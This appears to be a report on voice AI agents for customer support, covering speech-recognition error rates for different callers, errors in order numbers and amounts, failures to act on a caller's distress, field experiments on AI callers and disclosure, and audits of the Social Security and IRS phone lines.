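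| Speakers | Word error rate | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Americans | 8.5% | 2.8% for white Americans | Ginjala and colleagues, most accurate model |
| Second-language English speakers | 6.6–13.0% | 4.4–7.0% for native speakers | Ayllon and colleagues, ten best systems |
| People with aphasia | 12–17% | 6–9% for people without it | Mei and colleagues, best and worst services |
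| People with severe dysarthria | Above 51% | About 1–2% for mild dysarthria, leading services | Alsayegh and Masood, eight services |

The rows come from different recordings and systems, so only the comparisons within each row are meaningful.

Some languages have no recogniser good enough for a support line. In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR)* (2026), models built specifically for three Ghanaian languages had word error rates of 54–75%, though they were tested on only 50 samples per dataset. *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026) describes one of the few tests on real support calls, in which several recognisers made substantial errors on recordings from Ethio Telecom. The researchers point to phone-line distortion and the many numbers in such calls. They could not publish the recordings because customers give their names and account details in them, so they released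 a synthetic test instead. This privacy problem probably helps explain why so much research uses speech from headsets and videos.

Background noise causes further errors. The ten best systems that Ayllon and colleagues tested had error rates below 4% with background music but 12–20% with noise such as traffic or a crowd. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation systems, found error rates between 39% and 95% when the microphone was distant and picked up several people talking. A caller using a speakerphone in a busy kitchen could face similar conditions.

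### How one wrong character can spoil a call

Suppose a caller says 25 words, one of which is an order reference, and the recogniser gets one character of it wrong. The word error rate is 4%, which is a good score, but the agent can't find the order.

Long references are hard to recognise correctly even when each character is easy. If a recogniser gets each character right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets a whole 10-character reference right only 82% of the time (0.98^10). To get 99% of these references right, it would need to recognise 99.9% of characters correctly.

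The calculation also shows how a gap between callers of 15 percentage points per character can become a gap of 76 points per reference. Suppose the 98% is an average of 99.5% for nine callers in ten and 84.5% for the tenth. The agent would get the whole reference right 95% of the time for the nine, but only 19% of the time for the tenth.

Names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses cause trouble in voice-agent logs and phone calls. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found frequent errors in these details in telecom and retail conversations. Callers who gave their phone number in the format the agent had asked for still had to repeat it, and more of them ended up with a human representative. Spelling out a name did not always help.

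*Auto Review* (2025) covers 9,456 calls to check patients' insurance benefits. The AI apparently made the calls and took down information from insurance staff. Names, reference numbers and group numbers needed correction in 10–13% of cases. Insurance staff read out such details every day, so ordinary customers may well be harder for the AI to understand.

Amounts of money carry a different risk, because a wrong amount can look plausible. In *SpeakPay* (2026), a small test of spoken payments in Nepali, the most common number error was an extra or missing zero, such as 50,000 for 5,000. A payment system may accept either amount, whereas a wrong order reference will usually produce an error message.

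The word error rate can also exaggerate problems. *Beyond Word Error Rate* found that GPT-Live spelled out 45% of the numbers written as digits in the script, for example writing "seven" for "7". A strict comparison counts this as an error, although the agent heard the number correctly. A company would learn more by measuring how often the right value reaches its order system.

### Remedies and the time they take

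The simplest remedy is for the agent to read the detail back. Suppose a caller takes six seconds to say a 10-character reference, and the read-back and the caller's "yes" take another eight. If the agent gets the reference right on 82% of attempts, confirming it takes 17 seconds on average, compared with six seconds without a check. For the caller whose reference it gets right only 19% of the time, the average is about 75 seconds, though a real caller might well give up sooner. The timings are illustrative, but the extra time falls mainly on the callers the agent understands least.

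Reading back also depends on the agent saying the characters correctly. *EVA-Bench* (2026) found that agents sometimes swapped letters or left out digits when they spoke, so a caller may reject a reference that the agent had recorded correctly. In the same test, which used simulated callers, between 60% and 92% of calls passed the identity check, depending on the system.

Keypad entry avoids speech recognition. Ten digits might take ten seconds, and the caller can usually skip the read-back. But letters are awkward to enter, and someone holding the phone to their ear has to move it to see the keys. Keypad entry could help a caller with severe dysarthria, but not everyone can use it. Alsayegh and Masood point out that voice is the most practical way for many people with motor impairments to use technology, and conditions such as cerebral palsy can affect both speech and movement.

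Matching against records takes the least of the caller's time. If the agent has already identified the caller, who has three open orders, it can pick the reference closest to what it heard and ask "Is this the order for the garden chairs?" The question takes about three seconds and is easier to check than ten characters. But matching only works for information the company already holds. It can't determine whether a new address is 14 or 40 Mill Road if both houses exist. It is also risky for identity checks, because accepting near misses makes it easier for an impostor to guess.

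A company can combine these methods by matching where possible, reading back any new address or amount, and offering the keypad after one failed attempt. If that fails too, transferring the caller is probably better than asking for the number again.

### When the voice contradicts the words

A speech-to-speech model, unlike a plain cascaded pipeline, can detect the doubt in a caller's "yes" and could act on it. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested whether four commercial models do so: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni.

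In three test scenarios, a person's words suggested one action and their voice another. In the first, an emergency dispatcher rings back after a dropped call, and a crying person insists that everything is fine. In the second, a bank checks an $8,400 transfer, and the customer approves it in a frightened voice. In the third, a community centre recruits volunteers, and someone agrees sarcastically. Each scenario also had a version with the same opening words in a calm or sincere voice. A language model wrote the person's later replies, and a speech synthesiser spoke them with the intended emotion. Five human listeners judged the emotional clips and recognised the emotion all 15 times.

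The researchers ran each version five times per model. In every run, all four models ended the call with the crying person and signed up the sarcastic volunteer. They approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 runs.

When the researchers played the opening clips and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four models usually answered correctly. One of those three, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, made no mistakes. The models therefore seem to have more trouble using emotion to decide what to do than recognising it.

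Instructions helped in the transfer scenario but hardly at all in the other two. When the researchers told the models not to approve a transfer on words alone if the customer sounded pressured, the models escalated the frightened customer's case in 15 of 20 runs and still approved most of the calm customer's transfers. A similar instruction to the dispatcher made the models mention the person's distress more often, but this may not have made the person any safer, because the models kept the line open in only one of 20 runs.

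The experiment is limited as evidence about support lines. The agent placed the call in all three scenarios, whereas support calls are inbound. The dispatcher's instructions described the call as "short, routine", which may have encouraged the models to end it. Each model had only five runs, but the results were consistent across models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The experiment also didn't include human staff, who might miss some of the same signals when busy.

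### Distressed and confused callers

For RW-Voice-EQ, the Hume AI benchmark, Ayllon and colleagues had people rate the responses of 15 voice agents, including cascaded pipelines. In some scenarios, a caller confirmed an action while sounding hesitant, afraid or confused. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored highest at 3.76 out of 5, followed by GPT Realtime 2 at 3.74. The ratings cover how well the agents responded, not whether they would have held back a transfer.

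The researchers also gave the agents either the caller's audio or only a transcript. With the audio, 10 of the 15 agents did worse in one set of scenarios, and 10 did better in another. GPT Realtime 2 did slightly better with the audio in both, by 0.17 points. A cascaded pipeline ranked first on a separate question about responding to emotionally ambiguous messages. Perhaps a careful reply to the words alone often satisfies a rater, even when the agent hasn't picked up the emotion.

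The best audio model named the exact emotion in only 22.7% of clips, although it had to choose from 48 labels, many of them similar. When asked which of two clips expressed an emotion more strongly, the best model was right 88.5% of the time. Companies that transfer callers who show signs of distress might therefore do better to compare a caller's voice with how the same caller sounded a minute earlier than to try to label the emotion, but the benchmark did not test this on live calls.

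Anger does not seem to make speech especially hard to transcribe. The ten best recognisers made fewer errors on angry or frightened speech than on excited or amused speech. Sad and anxious speech fell in between, with error rates of 8–12%. An agent may therefore transcribe an angry caller's words well and still handle the call badly.

An agent may mistake a confused caller's hesitant "yes" for consent. This also makes reading details back less reliable, because a caller who has lost track may agree to the wrong house number. Asking the caller to say the number again is a better check than asking for a yes, though it takes longer. A fixed rule that a person must review any transfer above a certain amount would protect a frightened customer even if the agent ignored the fear in their voice. Neither study tested such safeguards or followed real customers, and both predate GPT-Live becoming available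 to other companies.

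## Field experiments on live phone lines

Recordings and simulated callers show where a voice agent goes wrong, but they can't show whether customers then ask for a person, complain or give up. To find out, a company has to choose at random which callers get the agent and compare them with the callers who don't. A before-and-after comparison is weaker because staffing, prices and the reasons people call may change over the same months.

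The clearest field experiment on a support line dates from 2018, before voice agents were built on large language models. It compared an early voice agent with a phone menu, so it doesn't show how callers would have fared with a person. Other randomised evidence comes from text chat, debt collection, job interviews and sales calls.

### A telecom company replaces its phone menu

*Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied a large telecom company that replaced its phone menu with an AI system callers could talk to. The company made the change for its own reasons and customers called as usual, so the study didn't affect anyone's behaviour.

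The company appears to be a Chinese operator with more than 10 million customers. From 19 December 2018 to 9 January 2019, it divided customers by the last digit of their phone number. Those with a 1 or a 7 reached the AI, and those with a 3, 5 or 9 still got the menu. One set of records covers 28,288 customers in the AI group and 40,808 in the menu group, with no significant difference in age, sex or time as a customer. Dividing customers by last digit is almost random if they don't choose their numbers. Some people in China pay extra for an 8 and avoid a 4, but neither digit was part of the comparison.

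Callers could tell the AI that they wanted to change their account, check their balance or report a fault, and could ask for a person if its answer didn't help.

Wang and colleagues published a first version of their results in 2020. In the 2023 journal version, they also describe how the effects changed over time.

| Outcome, compared with the menu | 2020 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Length of calls | Longer | Temporarily longer in the automated part |
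| Demand for a person | No significant increase | Temporary increase |
| Complaints | Fewer | Persistently fewer |

The two versions' findings on how often callers asked for a person seem to conflict, but both could be right. If more callers asked for a person in the first few days and the effect then faded, the average over the whole period might show no increase. A contact centre would still need extra staff for those first days.

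"Persistently" probably means only weeks, because the operator had moved everyone to the AI by mid-January 2019 and there was no longer a menu group for comparison.

Complaints were also rare. In February 2019, customers complained after 0.58% of AI conversations at what seems to be the same company. Even if customers had complained twice as often after using the menu, the AI would have prevented only about six complaints per thousand calls.

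The AI reduced complaints about simple requests, whether or not customers had used it before. With more complicated requests, complaints fell as customers gained experience, which Wang, Huang and colleagues interpret as learning. Selection could explain some of this fall, because customers who had a bad first call may have gone to a shop or the website the next time, leaving the more contented ones on the phone.

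Complaints fell most among older customers, women and people who had used the menu a lot. Older customers may have benefited because many older people find keypad menus hard to use. Speech recognisers make more mistakes with the very old, but most of the company's older customers were presumably well under 85.

Callers whom the AI misheard were more likely to ask for a person and to complain. The AI did not mishear callers at random, so background noise or the kind of problem they had could explain some of the difference, but mishearing probably had at least some effect.

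The operator's records show no sign that the AI reduced the work of human representatives. An analysis used the menu group's calls to predict what the AI group's calls would have been like without the change. The number of calls reaching representatives each day did not differ significantly from the prediction, but the calls lasted significantly longer. The AI may have handled simple requests and left representatives the difficult ones, but that should have reduced the number of calls reaching them. Callers may also have found it easier to ask the AI for a person than to find the right key in the menu, which would have offset the reduction. The longer calls cost the representatives money, because the company paid them by the number of calls.

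These results cover only the first three weeks, and a current agent can complete far more requests than one from 2018. But the comparison is relevant to any company that has a phone menu. The menu already keeps some calls from reaching staff, so a voice agent saves labour only on the additional calls it resolves.

### Most complaints followed calm conversations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Does Customers’ Emotion toward Voice-Based Service AI Cause Negative Reactions?*, studied which customers complained once the menu was gone. They used a language model to label the emotion in each of 285,106 conversation transcripts from February 2019 as positive, neutral or negative, and checked whether the customer later complained.

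They report complaint rates of 26% after negative conversations and 17% after neutral ones. These rates are high because they discarded most of the conversations without a complaint, a common way of analysing rare events, so that one in six of the remaining records had a complaint. Scaling the figures back up to all the conversations gives much lower rates.

| Emotion in the transcript | Conversations | Complaints | Complaint rate |
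|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 25,205 | 6 | 0.02% |
| Neutral | 239,841 | 1,466 | 0.61% |
| Negative | 20,060 | 193 | 0.96% |

Customers who sounded negative were more likely to complain than those who sounded neutral, and the gap widened when the researchers compared similar customers and calls. However, 88% of complaints followed conversations that the software had labelled neutral.

A company that transfers callers only when software detects frustration would have missed most of these people. The software analysed only the words, and a current model that analyses the caller's voice might do better. But some customers may have been calm during the call and become annoyed a week later, when the fault came back or the bill was still wrong, and no emotion detector could have picked that up during the call.

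### Few newer trials

One search of the preprint site arXiv and two general web searches found no randomised trial or staggered roll-out from 2025 or 2026 that tested a voice agent on an inbound support line. In a staggered roll-out, teams or branches get the new system at different times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The searches did not cover news archives, medical databases or trial registries, so such a study may exist. Companies may also have run trials without publishing the results.

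Such studies are feasible in contact centres. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues, 2025) used a staggered roll-out at a financial services company to evaluate an AI tool that gives human representatives feedback on their calls. The tool cut handling time by 10%, with larger effects for newer staff, who put clients on hold for less time. Customer satisfaction rose slightly. The AI never spoke to a customer, so this is evidence about training people, but the same method would work for a voice agent.

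Wang and colleagues (not the telecom researchers) analysed Alibaba's randomised trial in text chat, which involved 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba collected two weeks of baseline data, then gave the treatment group an AI agent for 17 days. A worker's initial enthusiasm or clumsiness with a new tool could easily last that long. Alibaba began giving the agent to all workers the day after the trial ended, which left no comparison group to show whether the effects lasted.

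*Selling in the Wild* (2026) concerns sales by text chat, but companies could adapt its design for the phone. It covers 20 websites that sell furniture, hotel rooms, holiday rentals and beauty products. Visitors who arrive during staffed hours get either an AI that says it is an AI or the site's usual staff. The staff, 59 people across the sites, keep their normal tools, pay incentives and hours. The design therefore compares the options a company actually chooses between, unlike a trial in which the AI passed for human.

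The design also sets in advance how much worse the AI may be. The AI passes only if the 95% confidence interval for the relative difference between its sales rate and the staff's lies entirely above −10%. A retailer could apply the same rule to resolved calls. If staff resolved 80% of address changes, the trial would have to show that the agent resolved more than 72%. Setting the margin beforehand prevents a manager who has already paid for the agent from deciding afterwards that a 15% shortfall is acceptable.

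### Debt collection

The nearest randomised comparisons of AI and human voices come from other kinds of phone work. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that AI was substantially less effective than human callers in outbound debt collection calls to people who were late with a loan payment. They found this both in a randomised experiment and with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off that determines their treatment. These people should be much alike, so a sudden difference in repayment at the cut-off probably comes from the treatment.

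Handing the borrowers over to human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers first called by the AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people. They were also more likely to miss later payments.

One per cent is a small amount, about $5 on a late payment of $500. The later missed payments seem more important, because they suggest that the first few days changed how borrowers treated the lender. Borrowers may have concluded that a lender who left the calls to a machine was not very serious about the debt, or a promise made to a person may be harder to break.

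Debt collectors have to persuade people to make payments they would rather avoid, but a customer calling to update an address needs no persuasion. The AI's weakness at persuasion is therefore little evidence of how well it would handle simple support calls. It may matter more when a representative has to persuade a caller to accept a payment plan or keep a contract.

The lasting effect of a poor start may carry over. In the condition for referring a call, f is the extra loss from a failed attempt by the agent. Companies would naturally estimate f from the call itself, for example from the minutes wasted or a lower satisfaction score. If a failed attempt also makes a customer less loyal for the next year, the true f is higher, and the agent should transfer difficult calls sooner.

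### Job interviews

AI did better in job interviews. In Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The 48 vacancies were all entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). In all three groups, human recruiters made the hiring decisions based on the interviews and a standardised test.

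According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days than interviews by human recruiters. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants' ratings of the interview and the recruiter were similar whether an AI or a person conducted the interview.

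In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, AI interviews led to 18% more people starting jobs and 17% more still being there after a month, so the share of starters who stayed was about the same (1.17 / 1.18 = 0.99). The paper describes candidates interviewed by the AI as more likely to stay in their jobs, which is true of all applicants taken together, but mainly because more of them got a job. The AI interviews helped recruiters find more people worth hiring, apparently without making them better at spotting who would quit.

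In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel call AI agents "information-collection technologies", which fairly describes what the experiment tested. The AI asked questions, and people decided what to do with the answers. The closest equivalent on a support line is an agent that takes the caller's name, order number and problem, then passes the call to a human representative. The results give some reason to think that AI could do this part of the job as well as a person. The experiment didn't test an agent that changes records, and an AI that only conducts interviews has little opportunity to falsely report that it has completed a task.

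Job applicants are also unusually cooperative. They want to make a good impression and have set time aside, so they are unlikely to shout at the interviewer. A customer calling for the third time about a missing parcel has neither reason to be patient.

### Telling callers that they are talking to an AI

Companies that fear losing callers have a reason to hide that an AI is answering. The strongest evidence that this fear is justified comes from outbound sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received a highly structured sales call from either a person or an AI. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Some learned at the start that the caller was an AI, some after the conversation, some only after buying something,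 and some not at all.

When the AI didn't disclose that it was an AI, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. Disclosure at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. These figures imply that an AI that identified itself at the start sold at most about 80% as much as inexperienced staff (4 × 0.203 = 0.81).

Hang-ups explained only part of the loss. Customers who knew they were talking to an AI were curt, kept the call short, and thought the AI less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although an identical AI had done well with customers who didn't know. The loss was smaller when the disclosure came later, and among customers who had used AI before. But late disclosure is hardly a solution, because it keeps customers from knowing during the part of the call when they might have wanted to, and some laws may not allow it.

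Upfirst, which sells AI receptionists to small businesses, reports the opposite for inbound calls. *AI Customer Service Shift* (2026), an article from the news agency ANI, describes the company's analysis of 450,702 calls to 503 of its receptionists, each with at least 200 calls. Receptionists that disclosed they were AI had about 20% fewer hang-ups. Alfredo Salkeld, a co-founder, concludes that the worry about callers recoiling from AI is mistaken.

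The two findings could both be right. Someone who receives a sales call didn't ask for it and can use "I'm an AI" as a reason to end it, whereas someone who rings a dentist wants an appointment and so has a reason to stay on the line. The outcomes also differ, because a caller can stay on the line, as many customers in Luo and colleagues' experiment did, and still trust the AI less. Callers in 2026 also have far more experience with AI than those of 2019, and experience reduced the loss in that experiment.

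People may also have been comparing the AI with different things. In 2019, the alternative was a salesperson. *AI was supposed to make phone calls obsolete* (2026), a rather promotional article in The Sociable, reports that 31.7% of the calls that Upfirst's receptionists answered came after hours or when the line was busy. Many of these callers would otherwise have reached voicemail rather than a person. The article suggests that callers hesitate largely because they don't know what they have reached, and that they stop hesitating once they are told plainly. This is plausible for the first seconds of a call, when a fluent recorded voice could be an answering machine.

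### Why the Upfirst figures don't show a cause

Each business chose its own greeting, and those that disclosed may differ from the others in ways that also affect hang-ups. Suppose that, whatever the greeting, dentists' patients hang up on 10% of calls and people who have clicked on a roofer's advertisement hang up on 30%. If 60% of the calls to disclosing receptionists are for dentists, compared with 40% of the calls to the others, and the rest are for roofers, the hang-up rates are 18% and 22%. Disclosure would then appear to reduce hang-ups by 18% even though it had no effect.

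Upfirst adjusted for some other factors, but it could adjust only for differences it had recorded. Businesses that disclosed the AI in their greeting may, for instance, have taken more care over everything else. According to The Sociable, AI receptionists that could perform tasks such as booking appointments or transferring calls, and were well trained on the business, had 30–40% lower odds of a hang-up. Upfirst would have to separate the effect of the greeting from the effect of a well-configured product.

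The analysis itself gives another reason for doubt, because all the AI settings together explained only about 13% of the differences in hang-up rates between businesses. Many callers hung up within the first few seconds, before they had spoken to the AI, and a disclosure can't influence people who leave before they hear it. Salkeld similarly thinks the raw hang-up rate reflects the phone number's reputation more than the receptionist's quality.

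The large number of calls does little to solve this problem. It makes each business's hang-up rate more precise, but the comparison is still between 503 businesses. Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. For example, Upfirst found no measurable difference between male and female voices, but Jia, Hu and colleagues argue in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (2025) that firms have to match the voice to the situation. A voice that suits a law firm but puts off a dog groomer's customers would seem to make no difference on average.

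Other company figures suggest the opposite. Answering Service Care, which answers calls for other businesses, analysed more than a million calls. In an article for the International Franchise Association, it reports that callers abandoned about 4% of calls with a live person and up to nearly 25% with a disclosed AI. This comparison can't isolate the effect of disclosure, because callers might have abandoned as many calls, or more, with an undisclosed AI. Whether a caller reached a person or an AI may also have depended on the client or the time of day.

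Willing (2025), in *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust*, describes the same numbers as a jump that happens "when callers realize they're speaking to AI". The comparison doesn't support that wording, because it has no group of callers who didn't realise they were speaking to AI.

A vendor could answer this question for its own customers cheaply by having the software choose at random, for each call, between a greeting with a disclosure and one without. If 20% of callers hang up without a disclosure and 16% hang up with one, about 1,500 calls in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Upfirst's data set was about 150 times that size. The vendor should also count resolved calls and requests to speak to a person.

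Where the law requires companies to disclose their use of AI, they can't randomly withhold the disclosure but can vary its wording. Researchers at the University of Cologne registered a trial of this kind, *Justification for AI Use* (2025), for the last weeks of 2025. It tests whether a small change in how outbound customer service calls frame the use of AI makes customers more willing to engage. An AI handles the calls from start to finish.

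## Deployed systems: audits of public phone lines and company case reports

Companies rarely publish their call records, but government auditors can obtain records from public bodies. These audits have no randomly chosen comparison group, but they cover everyone who called, including people who gave up.

Two US agencies use automated systems to answer tens of millions of callers a year. The tax authority's voicebots completed only 17% of the calls they took in early 2026. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, counts a much larger share of its calls as handled by automation, but it doesn't survey those callers on whether they got what they needed.

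### The Social Security phone line

AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports in *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* that the US Social Security Administration (SSA) added an AI phone bot to its national number in April 2025. The bot opens by asking how it can help, and callers can say "agent" to ask for a person. *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), from the SSA Office of the Inspector General, describes a conversational chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. Other automated services let callers confirm their benefits, replace a Medicare card or check a claim. The bot therefore seems to do less than the voice agents that change orders and accounts, and its most likely failure is an unhelpful answer.

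Senator Elizabeth Warren requested the audit after a dispute about waiting times. According to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), her staff had made test calls and waited an average of an hour and 45 minutes for a person, and many of their calls dropped.

The auditors found that the Social Security Administration's national number received 93.5 million calls in the fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025. Automation handled 37% of them and employees 35%. Callers abandoned another 25%, and 3% got a busy signal. The auditors recalculated the agency's monthly figures, judged them accurate and concluded that service had improved.

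"Handled by automation" roughly means that the caller got some response from the automated system and never reached an employee. The SSA separately counts callers who hung up before giving a response or completing a task, and there were 3.8 million of these between May and September 2025. But someone who asks about survivors' benefits, hears about retirement benefits and hangs up would apparently count as served.

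The SSA has few ways to find out how often that happens. It invites callers to take a survey after they speak to an employee, and 87% of those who answered the question said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. Callers who deal only with automation don't get the survey. They can use the feedback form on the website, but it covers every kind of service. The agency also reviews transcripts, but a transcript won't show whether someone had to call again.

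### Counting the automated calls

The 37% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because until April 2025 the SSA counted automated responses instead of calls. A caller who asked how to replace a card and then where to find an office was counted twice. The auditors explain the correction but give no revised total for the earlier months.

Figures that the Social Security Administration (2026) sent to a senator make it possible to separate the two periods. Automation served 24.7 million callers from October 2024 to April 2025, which leaves about 10 million of the year's 34.7 million for the five months after the correction. Its share of incoming calls fell from 42% to 29% between those periods, and was 27% from October 2025 to April 2026. Some of the fall may be real, because a change in benefit law brought a surge of calls in early 2025. Still, 27–29% is probably a better estimate of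 automation's current share than 37%.

Other official percentages have different denominators. In July 2025 the agency said that the bot handled nearly 41% of calls, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. Automation accounted for about 39% of the callers *served* between May and September, so the 41% may leave out everyone who gave up or got a busy signal. It also appears to include calls that the older automated services handled, not the bot.

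The AI bot can't have handled most of the year's 34.7 million automated calls. In April 2025, when the bot was introduced, the SSA served 6.6 million callers by all methods combined. At least 18 million of the automated calls must therefore have come before April, when callers had only the earlier automated services on a phone platform introduced in August 2024.

The auditors cite a rise in automated calls, from about 300,000 a month in fiscal 2024 to almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025, to illustrate the benefit of the platform's AI features. But the SSA's own figures show 6.7 million automated calls in the first seven months of fiscal 2024, or nearly a million a month. The auditors say they did not check the 2024 data.

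| National number, October to April | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 48.2 million | 58.8 million | 48.3 million |
| Callers served by employees | 16.3 million | 17.5 million | 22.9 million |
| Callers served by automation | 6.7 million | 24.7 million, including some double counting | 13.2 million |
| Average speed of answer | 34.0 minutes | 20.3 minutes | 8.4 minutes |

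The first and last columns are the best to compare because they cover almost the same number of calls. Employees served 6.6 million more callers than two years earlier, and automation served 6.4 million more. If most of those automated calls helped the caller, automation accounts for about half of the improvement on this line.

The pattern was different at local offices, where employees served 20% fewer callers by phone than two years earlier. Automated services, which the offices did not have in 2023–24, took 5.7 million calls. Permanent staff across the agency fell by 15%. Automation may have allowed the SSA to move employees from local phones to the national number, but the figures don't show whether local callers fared better or worse.

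### A two-hour wait that counts as zero

The SSA's main published measure of waiting is the average speed of answer, which fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes in September. It counts only the time after a caller asks for an employee, so it excludes time spent with the bot and the menu, though that averaged only 2.6 minutes between May and September. It also excludes callers who give up on the bot. The National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare, an advocacy group, complains that it leaves out callers who end up in self-service without getting their problem solved.

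Call-backs distort the measure far more. Anyone who accepts the first offer of a call-back counts as having waited zero minutes. In fiscal 2025, 9.3 million callers stayed on hold and reached an employee after an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov. Another 23.8 million took a call-back, which came after an average of 109 minutes. The average wait across both groups was therefore about 95 minutes. Counting each call-back as a zero-minute wait lowers the average to about 17 minutes, close to the 15 or 16 that the agency reported.

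Even the 95-minute figure excludes people who never got through. At the end of each day, the SSA cancels any call-backs it hasn't made. It counts these as abandoned calls, along with calls from people who hung up or missed three attempts to reach them.

A draft of the audit included a "total wait time", which averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025. The figure was removed after the SSA reviewed the draft, according to a Washington Post article quoted in *You Can't Trust Social Security's IG* (2026), a blog post. The published audit still contains enough data to estimate it. If the share of callers who took a call-back was 72% every month, the same as for the whole year, the average total wait was about 50 minutes in September and two hours and 17 minutes in January. The deletion raises concerns about the auditors' independence, but the remaining numbers seem sound.

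The Social Security Administration (2025) responded that the audit had confirmed its figures and that the "average wait time" had fallen to 7 minutes. That figure is the average speed of answer, which the agency presented as the wait. Commissioner Frank Bisignano has told lawmakers that the agency stopped publishing some of the longer waiting times because they might discourage people from calling.

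Waits also fell on the less flattering measures. The average time on hold fell from a peak of an hour and 40 minutes in January 2025 to 19 minutes in September, and the wait for a call-back fell from two and a half hours to about one. Much of this probably came from extra staff. In July the SSA began assigning about 1,000 local office employees to the national number each day, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in one month. Romig and O’Connor (2026), in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, object that these employees received only a few hours of training and left other work undone. Both write for a left-leaning think tank, and the auditors didn't examine the effect on local offices.

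In June 2026, Bisignano told Congress that phone waits had fallen by 75% under the current leadership, according to ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration, its chief says things* (2026). The figure matches the fall from 34.0 minutes to 8.4 in the table, but that fall is measured from the winter of 2023–24, long before Bisignano took over, and still counts call-backs as zero wait. Measured from the following winter, the fall was 59%. The same article notes that the inspector general's latest report to Congress also found measurable progress in phone service, so an outside body has confirmed the direction of the change, if not its size.

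### What callers heard from the bot

AARP called Social Security's national number about 25 times in late 2025. The bot could not answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate payment with different rules. When the tester asked how to estimate a future benefit, the bot recommended the agency's website and said callers who had finished could hang up. When asked again, it gave a similar but more detailed answer. AARP calls the test unscientific and doesn't report how many calls went well.

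Kristen Dama, a lawyer at a legal-aid organisation in Philadelphia, told AARP about a client who asked the Social Security Administration's phone bot whether the agency had processed an appeal over an overpayment. The bot replied with information about railway pensions and domestic partnerships. Other clients said the bot treated their question as answered and disconnected them. Dama also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, so the earliest complaints are a poor guide to how it works now.

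One early problem was getting past the bot to a person. John McGing, a former Social Security Administration (SSA) employee, called on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid being overpaid. The bot repeatedly gave stock answers to questions he hadn't asked. Pressing keys didn't help, and he reached a person only because of a glitch. Government Executive (2025) reported that a group of senators cited similar news reports in a June 2025 letter about the bot.

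Marcela Escobar-Alava, the SSA's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News that the agency had worked on such a bot earlier but wanted first to clean up the policy data it drew on. Other former officials said the agency had tested the technology and considered it unready. They were criticising the administration that replaced theirs, and the agency didn't answer the reporters' questions, but their account fits the complaints. A bot that matches questions to 74 stock answers will handle those questions well but do badly when the problem depends on the caller's own case.

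Callers to this line are also more likely than most to need help explaining their problem. Dama said many of the organisation's clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them get to the point. A bot that waits for a clear question does not give them this help.

### The tax authority's voicebots

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses voicebots to answer some enquiries so that fewer people wait for an employee. In the 2026 filing season, roughly January to mid-April, the bots received 4% more calls than a year earlier and completed 17% of them. Most callers transferred to an employee or disconnected, according to the *Review of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an organisation within the IRS that represents taxpayers.

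The IRS figure of 17% is far below the containment rates of 60% to 97% that vendors report, but those rates count people who hang up as contained, and the IRS figure apparently doesn't. If 17 of every 100 callers to the voicebots finished, 40 hung up and 43 transferred, a vendor could truthfully report a containment rate of 57% for the same line. The review doesn't give the actual split between transfers and hang-ups. It also doesn't define "completed", so some of the 17% may have received a wrong answer.

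Tax calls may also be unusually hard to automate. People with simple questions can often find the answer online, and questions about a caller's own return require an identity check. The 17% is better evidence about the IRS's voicebots than about what a current voice agent could do for a retailer.

Ground News' *The 10 Most Serious Problems Taxpayers Have With The IRS* (2026), a news summary, reports that the IRS received more than 100 million calls in fiscal 2025. Employees answered about 30 million, and about 35 million went to voicebots. If the bots completed 17% of those calls too, they finished about 6 million, and the other 29 million ended in a transfer or a hang-up.

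Employees did not make up the difference, answering 9.9 million of 48.1 million calls (21%) in the 2026 filing season, down from 25% a year earlier (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2026). The average time on hold rose from 8 minutes to 14. The call totals leave out voicebot calls because data on them were missing for some phone lines, according to a footnote in the service's full report to Congress. Without those data, the IRS can't calculate what share of all its callers got help.

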